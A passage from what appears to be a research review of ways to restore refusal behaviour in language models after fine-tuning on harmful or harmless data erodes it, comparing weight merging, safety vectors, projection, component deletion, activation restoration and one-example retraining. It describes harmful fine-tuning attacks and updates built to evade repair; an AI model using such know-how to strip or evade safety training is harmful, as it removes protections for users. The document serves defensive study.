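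## Whether projection and weight merging work by direction or by shrinking the update

Several of the steering experiments compared a persona vector with a random vector of the same length. Weight-editing repairs need a similar control, because a projection usually shortens the weight update as well as changing its direction. The simplest kind of weight merging only shortens the update, so a projection has to outperform merging before its success counts as evidence about direction.

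### Merging with the original model

To merge a fine-tuned model with its original, average the two sets of weights, giving the original a share α between 0 and 1:

αW + (1 − α)W′ = αW + (1 − α)(W + ΔW) = W + (1 − α)ΔW.

With α = 0.3, the merged model keeps 70% of every change that fine-tuning made, whether the change taught the model something or damaged its safety.

If safety and task losses are both roughly quadratic, such a merge removes a larger share of the safety damage than of the task improvement. In Springer and colleagues' approximation, the safety damage grows with the square of the update's length, so merging multiplies it by (1 − α)². Suppose the task loss is also quadratic, with its lowest point at the fine-tuned weights. Merging then gives up only α² of the improvement. At α = 0.5, the merged model has 25% of the damage and 75% of the improvement; at α = 0.3, it has 49% and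 91%. These figures hold only for small updates, but they explain how a merge can look selective even though it shrinks the update equally in every direction.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this on three chat models, which they trained with LoRA on four harmless tasks. They chose the original model's share of the merge based on task performance on held-out data, not safety. The table gives some of their results on the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, as judged by a classifier.

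| Model and task | Attack success rate: original, fine-tuned, merged | Task score: original, fine-tuned, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, medical answers | 1.2%, 38.9%, 4.1% | 0.524, 0.571, 0.574 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 1.2%, 12.4%, 6.4% | 61.3%, 67.8%, 69.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 1.2%, 11.7%, 4.3% | 71.6%, 74.2%, 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 9.1%, 17.9%, 12.3% | 24.2%, 65.9%, 67.0% |

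In all four cases, merging removed more than half of the damage. The merged model also did the task slightly better than the fine-tuned one, probably because the full update had gone a little past the best point for the task. Merging also brought back most of Llama's general ability to follow instructions, which fine-tuning had reduced, as we would expect from a partial return to the original model.

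The amount of shrinkage seems to matter more than the merging formula. Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which moves between the two models along an arc instead of a straight line. On the medical task, SLERP left Llama's attack success rate at 24.3%, compared with 4.1% for plain averaging. A fine-tuned model is so close to its original that the arc and the line nearly coincide, so the gap probably arose because Farn and colleagues chose how much of each model to use separately for each method.

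Plain averaging uses no information about safety, yet it restored refusals and preserved skill in models fine-tuned on harmless data. People often cite that combination as evidence for a safety subspace, so projection would have to outperform averaging to support that claim.

### Repairs that bring in a new direction

Other forms of merging use a third model, and with it information about direction. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned weights. To find it, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Call the resulting weight update H. The safety vector is the original model minus the harmful one, or −H, and the repaired model is

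W + ΔW − γH,

where γ sets the strength. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

RESTA's effect depends on how ΔW and H are related. If ΔW is (0.6, 0.8) and H is (1, 0), the repaired update is (0.1, 0.8), which has lost most of its harmful component. If ΔW is instead (0, 1), it has no harmful component to remove, and RESTA changes it to (−0.5, 1). This moves the model past its original position, in the direction opposite to H. If this restores safety, shrinkage can't be the reason, because the repaired update is longer than the original one.

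On HarmfulQA, whose questions cover different topics from those used to make the safety vector, RESTA cut the average share of unsafe answers from 18.2% to 5.9% after LoRA training on five harmless datasets. After full fine-tuning, the share fell from 10.6% to 1.5%, the same as the original model's. On another set of questions, the repaired models gave unsafe answers 0.65% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 1.51% for the original. A vector made from English questions also reduced unsafe answers in Vietnamese, from 53.6% to 27.4% after LoRA training.

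Bhardwaj and colleagues set a random 30% of the update's entries to zero and enlarged the others so that the update was not weakened on average. Used alone, this lowered the average unsafe rate on their main test only from 33.6% to 31.5%, while subtracting half of H lowered it a lot. They did not try a random vector of the same length, but the difference makes a directional effect likely. However, a push away from harmful training could help no matter what had caused the loss of refusals.

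Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, combined merging with Safe LoRA's test for suspect matrices. They trained a second LoRA update, S, on up to 2,500 safety examples. In each matrix that failed the test, they replaced ΔW with

βΔW + (1 − β)S.

On the mathematics data, β was 0.8 for the Llama models and 0.7 for Qwen-2. The selected matrices therefore lost only 20% to 30% of the fine-tuned update, far less than a typical projection removes. They also gained part of a new update that favors refusal.

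| Repair | Update afterward | Where the direction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plain merging | (1 − α)ΔW | nowhere |
| Safe LoRA | CΔW, in selected matrices | aligned minus unaligned weights |
| RESTA | ΔW − γH | training on harmful examples |
| SafeMERGE | βΔW + (1 − β)S, in selected matrices | training on safety examples |

### Four repairs side by side

Djuhera and colleagues compared all four repairs on models they had trained on school mathematics problems. Each cell below gives accuracy on the mathematics test, then the share of unsafe answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

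| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Plain merging | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7%, 5.0% | 27.4%, 27.8% | 25.9%, 9.5% | 24.9%, 7.5% | 26.2%, 10.2% | 27.0%, 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8%, 11.3% | 78.2%, 28.3% | 77.1%, 13.5% | 74.2%, 11.9% | 77.9%, 15.1% | 78.5%, 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4%, 18.2% | 70.1%, 25.3% | 69.3%, 17.4% | 60.7%, 18.8% | 74.4%, 22.3% | 72.9%, 8.2% |
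| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6%, 14.2% | 77.0%, 22.1% | 65.7%, 17.7% | 56.3%, 18.3% | 78.1%, 19.4% | 78.4%, 10.1% |

Plain merging made every model a little safer than Safe LoRA did, but Safe LoRA preserved more skill. The differences were small in the two Llama models. In Qwen-2.5, merging lost half of the gain in mathematics, while Safe LoRA kept all of it but removed only about a third of the added harm. Neither method was better at both safety and skill, so the table doesn't show that projection's choice of direction helped. A fair test would compare Safe LoRA with shrinking the update to the same length without projection. The formula that Djuhera and colleagues print for plain merging adds half of the original weights to the fine-tuned ones without scaling the total back down, so it isn't clear how much they shrank the update.

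Djuhera and colleagues found that RESTA removed nearly all of the mathematics gain in three of the four models. Bhardwaj and colleagues had found that, after LoRA training, mathematics accuracy was 26.4% both before and after the repair. They made H from only 100 examples, whereas Djuhera and colleagues used two larger collections of harmful requests, which may have produced a longer vector that affected more than safety.

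SafeMERGE left three of the four models safer than they had been before fine-tuning. Undoing the damage could not do that alone, so the extra safety must come from S, which on its own brought Llama-3.1's share of unsafe answers down to 6.3%. Because SafeMERGE partly adds new safety training, its success is only weak evidence of where the original safety training was lost.

Direction might still be useful for choosing which matrices to merge. To test this, Djuhera and colleagues selected matrices by how far they had moved, using Euclidean distance, instead of by cosine similarity. Selection by distance left Llama-3.1 with 17.4% unsafe answers and 42.1% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 8.8% and 78.5% for selection by direction. But 42.1% is also far below the original model's 73.8%. Mixing a little of a harmless safety update into some matrices shouldn't make a model so much worse than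 both of the models it was merged from, so something besides the selection may have gone wrong. Merging the same number of randomly chosen matrices would have been a more informative control.

### Removing the alignment directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, ran a more direct test. They began, as Safe LoRA does, with the difference V between an aligned model and its base model, then took the k output directions in which V is largest. If these directions form the columns of U, the repair is

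ΔW ← (I − UUᵀ)ΔW.

This is the reverse of what Safe LoRA does, and the right operation on the plain interference view.

They fully fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. They then removed more and more directions from the update and measured mathematics accuracy and harmfulness, which GPT-4o mini scored from 1 to 5. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of random directions. Because the update was spread evenly across directions, the random removals also took away about the same share of its squared length.

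As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more alignment directions, harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematics accuracy fell faster. Refusals of harmless requests stayed rare and general knowledge stayed level in the two models they checked, so blanket refusal or an inability to answer does not explain the drop in harmfulness.

Removing the alignment directions reduced harm neither faster nor more slowly than random removal, which is hard to reconcile with either of two views. Harm should have fallen faster if harmful training did its damage inside those directions, and more slowly if it did its damage outside them, as Hsu and colleagues assumed when they designed Safe LoRA.

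Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the operation that Safe LoRA resembles, keeping only the alignment directions, on models fine-tuned on purely harmful data. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score rose from 1.74 before fine-tuning to 3.41 after it. Keeping the leading 25% of the alignment directions gave a score of 2.34, compared with 1.91 for an equal number of random directions. In separate models trained only on mathematics, the alignment directions also preserved slightly more skill than random ones, with an accuracy of 24% against 23%. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a change along the alignment directions has a large effect on behavior, good or bad.

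To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, they compared the main directions of different updates. Let Q₁ and Q₂ hold the leading directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number. Their measure of overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. If fine-tuning on harmful data undid alignment in its own subspace, the harmful update should overlap most with the alignment update. Instead, it overlapped most with the mathematics update, and no layer of any model showed the expected pattern.

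This is good evidence against a safety subspace among the directions that training changes most, but weaker evidence against one among the directions it changes little. The measure counts only the directions that account for most of an update's length, and refusal could depend on a direction that accounts for very little of it. In the pruning experiment, deleting a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safe behavior, which suggests that safe behavior can depend heavily on a small part of the model.

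### Projection against equal shrinkage

Lee and colleagues gave a Safe LoRA-style projection the control it had lacked. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 harmful examples, which brought its refusals of harmful requests down to zero, and multiplied every update by

C = VVᵀ/σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of V. Safe LoRA's fast matrix divides VVᵀ by a different number, so the two turn the update in the same direction and differ only in how much they shrink it. The control multiplied each original update by ‖CΔW‖/‖ΔW‖. This gave every matrix the length that projection would have left and kept the direction that fine-tuning had produced.

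Suppose V is diagonal with entries 0.2 and 0.1, so that C has entries 1 and 0.25. Projection turns an update of (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.2), whose length is 0.63. The control shrinks the original update to the same length without changing its direction, which gives (0.38, 0.51). Since the two updates are equally long, any difference between the two models must come from direction.

| Treatment of the update | Length left | Refusal: all seven kinds of matrix, five passes | Refusal: attention only, three passes |
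|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Equal shrinkage | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% |

The ranges cover three training runs, each tested on 50 harmful requests. The original model refused 92% to 96% of such requests. Shrinking the update equally accounts for a large part of the recovery, at least half in the first setting. But projection did better in both settings, and the ranges don't overlap, so direction mattered too. The random subspace is the least useful comparison because it left the update three to five times as long as projection did.

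Against harmful updates that attackers had built to evade repair, equal shrinkage restored refusal as well as projection did.

Projection's advantage in the ordinary settings might still not depend on safety directions. C concentrates the update in the few directions where V is largest, and concentrating an update in any few directions might weaken it more than shrinking it evenly. One could test this by replacing C with a matrix that has the same singular values but random directions, rescaled so that the projected update has the same length as it does with C.

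Lee and colleagues also didn't measure whether the projection preserved any useful skill. Their training data for this test were purely harmful, so there was none to preserve. An update cut to a sixth of its length or less may retain little skill. When they projected only the matrices whose similarity was below 0.7, up to 31% of the update's length remained, and refusal recovered to only 6–12% in the attention-only setting.

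### How the two studies fit together

The two studies seem to disagree. Lee and colleagues found that an update confined to the alignment directions did less harm than an equally long update pointing elsewhere, while Ponkshe and colleagues found that it did more harm.

Part of the answer is how much of the update's length each repair left. Keeping 25% of the directions kept about 25% of the squared length, or half of the length, while Lee and colleagues' projection left no more than 17% of the length. Ponkshe and colleagues' closest comparison is their smallest subspace, which kept 1% of the directions and about a tenth of the length. At that size, Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score was 1.81 with alignment directions and 1.74 or 1.77 with random ones. These scores barely differ from each other or from the original 1.74. The clearest evidence that alignment directions carry extra harm therefore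 comes from repairs that shrank the update much less than Lee and colleagues' projection did.

The operators also differ. Ponkshe and colleagues kept or removed each direction entirely, while C keeps the largest in full and fades out the rest. The data also caused different amounts of damage for the repairs to undo. Lee and colleagues' models had stopped refusing altogether, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues' mixed data raised Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness only from 1.30 to 1.96, which leaves little room for one repair to beat another.

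Finally, one study counted refusals and the other graded harm, and these measures can give different results. Across Lee and colleagues' experiments, a rule for detecting refusals disagreed with a safety classifier on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In most of those cases, the answer was harmless but contained no recognizable refusal. A repair could therefore restore refusals without changing average harm as much, or the reverse.

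None of these differences supports the stronger claim that projection separates safety from skill. Ponkshe and colleagues measured both and found no separation, and Lee and colleagues found a directional effect on refusal alone. The evidence so far suggests that direction affects how much refusal a projection restores, and that shrinking the update often accounts for much of the restored refusal.

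### Removing the largest components

Lee and colleagues' own repair gives stronger evidence that direction matters, and it uses no information about alignment at all. Any weight update can be written as a sum of components, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

They deleted the first two components. In four models that had lost their refusals through short, attention-only training, this brought the refusal rate back to between 76% and 100%. Deleting two randomly chosen components never brought it above 26%.

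The random control removed much less of the update, as Lee and colleagues point out, so it can't separate direction from size, but their other measurements can. After attention-only training on 100 harmful examples, the top two components held about 69% of the update's squared length in Llama-3.1-8B, so deleting them left about 56% of its length. The shrinkage control cut a comparable update to 17% of its length or less, yet restored refusal to no more than 70%. Deleting two components did better while leaving at least three times as much of the update, so the harm must have been concentrated in them.

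Longer training weakened the repair. When Lee and colleagues adapted all seven kinds of matrix, deleting the update's top two components restored refusal to 85% after one pass over the data, 71% after three, 41% after five and 34% after eight. The top two components' share of the update's squared length rose from 50% to 61%, so the update had not become more spread out. But the whole update had grown so much that the part left after deletion was about three times as long after eight passes as after one. Size therefore matters here as well, because deleting the most harmful directions is enough only while the rest of the update is small.

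Deletion sometimes removed useful training too. In nine models trained on harmless instructions mixed with 5% to 35% harmful examples, deleting the top four components restored refusal to 98–100%. Lee and colleagues then looked for the smallest deletion that repaired each model and measured how much of its training remained. The repaired models kept 98% of their improvement in the probability they gave to reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in the overlap between their own answers and the reference answers. The largest components of an update evidently contain much of what a model learns to write, along with the harm.

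Lee and colleagues also could not tell in advance when the repair would fail. A warning based on how evenly the update's length was spread across its components caught only 3 of 14 failures when set to give false alarms on about 5% of harmless models.

### Restoring the activations

If deleting two components of the update can restore refusal, restoring one direction in the activations might too. Before testing this, Lee and colleagues replaced all of the fine-tuned model's activations after one layer, at every token, with the original model's. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this had almost no effect at layer 12 but restored refusal to 77–91% at layer 15. The original model's activations for a harmless request did not restore refusal, so the transplanted activations had to contain information about the harmful request.

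The later layers could therefore still turn healthy activations into a refusal, even though fine-tuning had changed their weights too. But the damage is not always in the middle layers. In the Llama models that lost refusal with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transplant began to work only at layer 27 or 28. Freezing those layers did protect refusal when the training data contained just five harmful examples. The model then refused 91–96% of harmful requests, compared with 16–24% when the same number of layers was frozen at the other end of the network.

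The damaged models' activations also still differed between harmful and harmless requests. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the original models' activations and applied it unchanged to the damaged models. Given one request of each kind, it ranked the harmful one higher 75% to 99.5% of the time. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that harmful and useful prompts produce activations in largely overlapping subspaces. Two groups can vary along the same directions and still have different averages, and a classifier needs only the difference in averages.

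However, the classifier worked nearly as well on base models that had never had safety training, so the surviving signal comes mostly from pretraining. The ranking also survived, but the scores had shifted so far that the original cutoff sorted at most 60% of requests correctly in 49 of 72 tests.

To test whether one direction was enough, Lee and colleagues collected the differences between the original and damaged activations in a matrix D and found the single direction u that accounts for most of them. They then added back either the part of D along u, uuᵀD, or the rest, D − uuᵀD.

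| Model and layer | Refusal: everything restored | One direction only | Everything but that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 of 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 of 48 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all matrices, layer 18 of 32 | 90% | 35% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention only, layer 22 of 32 | 93% | 0% | 10% |

In OLMo, a single direction accounted for the lost refusals. In Llama after attention-only training, either part alone restored little, but the two together restored almost all of the refusals. Adding the original model's refusal direction worked no better in Llama, where the best of many attempts reached 37% refusal, compared with 92% before the damage. Restoring one direction can therefore fully repair one model and fail in another, even after training on the same kind of harmful data.

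## Whether a few safety examples recover old behavior or teach it again

A little more training is a simpler repair than restoring activations. Guo and colleagues repaired safety with only ten refusal examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. The small number of examples needed seems to suggest that fine-tuning masks safety without erasing it. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), which describes another repair, expresses the same idea in its title.

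A repair experiment measures how much training it takes to restore refusal after fine-tuning, but not how much it took to teach refusal the first time. The argument that a few safety examples recover old behavior depends on comparing the two. If fine-tuning had erased refusal, teaching it again should take about as much training as it did originally. A handful of examples is too little for that, so on this argument they must revive something that was still in the weights.

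### One example, ten passes

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) cut the number of examples to one. In that example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant answers, "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." They trained damaged models on this pair for ten passes, or about ten updates, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten.

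The table gives attack success rates for three of the models. The second column shows the original rate, and the later columns show the rate after each kind of fine-tuning, followed by the rate after the repair.

| Model | Original | 100 harmful examples | Dialogue summaries | Mathematics | Mathematics and 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% → 0.0% | 30.9% → 0.0% | 7.6% → 0.0% | 93.6% → 0.0% |
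| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 97.0% → 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% → 10.0% | 33.9% → 10.3% | 14.5% → 9.1% | 96.4% → 10.0% |

The repair removed little of what the models had learned, lowering scores on the new task by at most 0.3 points across the harmless datasets. After Llama-2 had learned to write database queries, the repair left its accuracy at 99.4% and moved its general knowledge score (MMLU) from 45.78% to 45.76%. GPT-4.1's attack success rate fell from 12.4% to zero, while its score on the same task went from 100% to 99.8%. So the repair can't have worked by undoing the fine-tuning as a whole. Adding more safety examples made the models only slightly safer and began to lower task performance.

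When safety was repaired with one example, the choice of example turned out not to matter much. Zhang and colleagues searched 256 harmful requests, paired with refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat, for the example that would bring the damaged model closest to the original on harmful requests while changing it least on the new task. Because of this search, more information went into the repair than "one example" suggests. But after harmful training had raised Llama-2's attack success rate to 95.2%, a single refusal about illegal activity lowered it to 0.6%, and the least effective example, a refusal to write malware, lowered it to 16.4%. Another example, in which a user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question, lowered the rate to 0.0% for both Llama models.

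An example like that contains almost no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must already have had that knowledge. It may have come from safety training, but it could also have come from pretraining.

The repaired rates offer some support for the masking view. Llama was the safest of the three models both before the damage and after the repair, and Mistral was the least safe both times, whatever data had caused the damage. This would make sense if the example restored each model's original refusal behavior. But every repaired model in the table also ended up safer than it was originally. Restoring old refusals can't do that alone, so some of the refusals must be new.

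The amount of damage made little difference to the result of the repair. After 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, the same repair left rates of 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6%. This could mean that refusal stays intact underneath even heavy damage, or equally that the model learns refusal afresh, which might take the same few steps however much harmful training came before.

### The low-rank gradient

To explain why one example is enough, Zhang and colleagues split the gradient it produces in each weight matrix into components ordered by size, as Lee and colleagues did with weight updates. The largest 20 components accounted for 86% of the gradient's squared length in Llama-2 and 92% to 95% in the other three open models. The gradient also overlapped with the average gradient of all 256 safety examples, scoring 0.85 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 means that one set of directions contains the other.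 Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a small subspace, nearly opposite to the harmful gradient, and that a single refusal is enough to find it.

However, any short text produces a low-rank gradient. For one example of T tokens, the gradient of a weight matrix is

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_T x_Tᵀ,

where xₜ is the activation that enters the matrix at token t and δₜ is the error signal that comes back to its output. Each term has rank 1, so G has rank at most T. An example of 50 tokens can use at most 50 of 4,096 directions, whether it is a refusal or a recipe. To show that safety is special, the same analysis would have to give a higher rank for harmless examples of equal length.

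The overlap score has a related weakness. Together, the 256 examples contain thousands of tokens, so their average gradient may span nearly the whole space and contain almost any other gradient. The score would then be close to 1 even for a recipe, unless the comparison used only the leading directions.

Refusals may also produce similar gradients because they use similar words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared gradients in the last weight matrix of Llama-3-8B for several kinds of answer to the same harmful requests. The gradient for a fixed refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the gradient for an arbitrary fixed sentence, but −0.05 with the gradient for safe answers written for each request. Training on different kinds of safe answer can therefore move the weights in unrelated directions, which is hard to reconcile with a single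 small subspace for safety.

*Safety at One Shot* also includes a theorem about speed. Under its assumptions, the number of steps needed to bring the loss L within ε of its minimum L* is at most on the order of

r · (ℓ/μ) · log[(L₀ − L*)/ε],

where L₀ is the starting loss, r measures how few directions carry most of the curvature, ℓ bounds the curvature, and μ says how steep the loss must be when it is far from its minimum. The number of weights does not appear, and in the experiments Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes. But L is the loss on the safety example itself. The theorem explains how a model can learn one sentence in a few steps, and leaves open why it then refuses hundreds of other requests.

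### Mixing examples in, or giving them afterward

Researchers first used small amounts of safety data to prevent the loss of safety. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) credits *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) with first showing that adding refusals of harmful requests to ordinary instruction data makes a model much safer without reducing its general ability. Hsu and colleagues report that safety examples making up only 3% of the data were enough.

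Hsu and colleagues used Bianchi and colleagues' examples as a competitor to Safe LoRA. They always mixed in ten, however large the rest of the dataset was. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Other training data | Share of safety examples | Attack success: without them → with them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 9.1% | 95.76% → 1.21% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 0.9% | 45.45% → 10.30% |
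| About 50,000 Alpaca examples | 0.02% | 86.67% → 80% |

The ten examples worked best against data that directly contradicted them and worst against harmless data. So they probably failed on Alpaca because its many harmless examples diluted them, and Hsu and colleagues also attribute the failure to the dataset's size. The harmfulness score GPT-4 gave the Alpaca model barely fell either, from 2.25 to 2.04.

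Dilution could matter even though the model saw each safety example five times in all three cases, because the amount of other training in between differed. With five examples to a batch, a safety example came up about every second batch in the harmful set, every 22 batches in the dialogue set and every 1,000 batches in Alpaca. If each batch without a safety example weakened refusal by 0.1%, refusal would keep 99.8% of its strength from one safety example to the next in the harmful set, 97.8% in the dialogue set and only 37% in Alpaca. Dilution can't be the full explanation, though, because GPT-3.5 Turbo became no safer when Qi and colleagues doubled the number of refusals they mixed into Alpaca.

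Safety examples given after fine-tuning aren't diluted, because no other training follows them. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on its refusal only ten times, compared with 50 times in the Alpaca run. Mixing can therefore fail and late repair succeed whether or not the old refusals survived, so the contrast doesn't show which happened. It does suggest that the repair might disappear if ordinary training resumed.

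### The missing control

The masking argument needs a base model as a control, trained on the same single refusal for the same ten passes and tested on the same requests. If the base model learned to refuse about as well as the damaged chat models, the speed of repair would show that refusal is easy to learn, and there would be no reason to think that it had survived fine-tuning. The experiment would take minutes, but no published study appears to have done it.

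There is good evidence that base models can learn refusal quickly from more examples. Bianchi and colleagues' method taught safety to pretrained models, which had no earlier safety training to revive. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* trained a model on harmful and harmless requests, with one fixed refusal as the answer to every harmful request. Within about 100 steps, the model gave that refusal almost word for word, even to harmful requests it had not seen in training. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast.

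*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that base models already separate harmful from harmless requests along the refusal direction. Training therefore seems to attach a stock phrase to a distinction the model can already make. If a model learns to answer harmful requests with an irrelevant sentence as easily as with an apology, it could quickly learn to refuse without having retained any earlier refusal behavior.

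But the refusals that base models learned this way did not carry over well to other tests. In its main experiments, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* trained three base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones paired with stock refusals. On AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests, Mistral still gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time, Llama 3 41.9% and Qwen2.5 49.3%. For chat models from the same three families that had been damaged by purely harmful training, the rates after training on a single refusal were 16.4%, 0.0% and 10.0%. This is only a rough comparison, because the studies used different test requests and judges, and the harmless data may have diluted the refusals. Still, the large gap suggests that the damaged chat models had kept something that helped them apply a refusal broadly.

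Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closest to running the missing control. They started from base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and first taught them to follow instructions. They then trained the models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then on unsafe answers until their safety was back near its starting level, and finally on the safe answers again. All the models were about equally unsafe when the last stage began, but those with more earlier safety training relearned safe behavior faster.

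This is the best evidence that earlier safety training can leave a trace after the behavior is gone, though the trace isn't necessarily a working safety mechanism. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught models to write positive or negative film reviews, so faster relearning seems to be a general effect of repeated training. The last stage also used the same kind of data as the first, and the models may have partly retained its phrasing. A stronger test would use new safe answers in a different style.

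Harmful training also leaves a trace after safety training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained half of their Qwen1.5 models on harmful answers, then trained all of them on 1,000 safety examples that used the same requests. Afterward, all the models answered almost no harmful requests. Training on 200 harmful examples then raised the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate from near zero to 44.8% if it had earlier been trained on harmful answers, and to 32.9% if it had not. The smallest model showed a similar gap, but in the largest the difference was within the variation between runs. After 1,000 harmful examples, the gap in the 4-billion-parameter model had almost vanished.

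If quick relearning proves that fine-tuning only masked a model's safety, then the quick return of harmful behavior after a repair proves that the repair only masked the harm. Safety training and fine-tuning can both leave traces in the same weights, and calling either behavior the model's real one does not help explain the results.

### Elasticity and how long a repair lasts

A different theory holds that safety is lost because models drift back toward what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They start from the fact that a model which predicts text well can also compress it well. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller set of alignment data, and D₃ a little new fine-tuning data. Write γ₁ and γ₂ for how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and l for the size of D₃ relative to D₂. Their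 theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

The symbol Θ means the two sides grow in proportion, up to constant factors. If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the alignment data, new training damages the fit to the alignment data about a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker spring, representing the smaller dataset, stretches further.

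In one set of experiments, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training began safer but lost their safety faster, and ended up less safe than models with less of it. Safety fell steeply at first and then leveled off, as expected if the models were approaching a stable level set by pretraining. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

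Elasticity predicts that renewed fine-tuning should undo a repair made with one refusal almost at once, because so little data has very little influence on the model. But the theorem treats the model as if it had learned all the data together, whereas a repair comes last and so may have more influence than its size implies. Elasticity also can't explain why recovery is fast, because it pulls the model toward pretraining and away from refusal. Huang and colleagues similarly object that a pull toward pretraining does not predict why models with equal safety scores relearned at different speeds depending on their history.

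Their own theory adds that the variety of safe answers matters. In its simplest case, the pull on a model that answers safely with probability S is

−S n₊ + (1 − S) n₋,

where n₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens in safe answers, and n₋ is the same for unsafe answers. If every safe answer begins with the same word, n₊ is 1. If four openings are equally likely, it is 0.25. With S = 0.9 and n₋ = 0.1, the pull away from safety is 0.89 in the first case and about 0.22 in the second. In line with this, models that Huang and colleagues had trained on a fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training used only harmless Alpaca data.

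*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compared teaching Llama-3-8B stock refusals with teaching it safe answers that explained why each request was harmful. After training on 10,000 more Alpaca examples, the model gave harmful answers 79.8% of the time if it had learned stock refusals and 60.6% if it had learned the explanations. Neither kind of safety lasted well, and a repair with a single stock sentence seems about as fragile as a repair can be.

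How long a repair lasts may be better evidence of whether it recovered the old behavior than how quickly it works. If a repair brings back the original safety, the repaired model should withstand new training about as well as the original did. *Safety at One Shot* doesn't include this test, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports something close to it. It started with a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost refusal through an edit to its weights, and made it safe again with training guided by classifiers that read the model's activations. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, one retrained model rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 and another rose from 0.08 to 0.91, while the original chat model stayed at 0.12.

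In these models, the new safety was evidently not the old safety restored. The paper suggests, but did not test, that the later training overrode a small LoRA update. Editing a model to remove refusal may also destroy more than fine-tuning does, so the result might not hold for a model that lost its refusals through fine-tuning. The result also seems to count against elasticity, because the original model changed least even though it had presumably had the most safety training. However, Ji and colleagues tested their prediction with unsafe data, and harmless data may have a different effect.

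### Fast recovery under the three explanations

None of the three explanations implies that recovery should take a particular number of examples, so fast recovery doesn't count against any of them. On the interference view, fine-tuning has pushed the weights along a few directions that safety depends on, and training on one refusal pushes them back. *Safety at One Shot* reports that the safety gradient is nearly opposite to the harmful one, which fits this view. But a push toward refusal would look the same whether or not those directions had produced refusals before.

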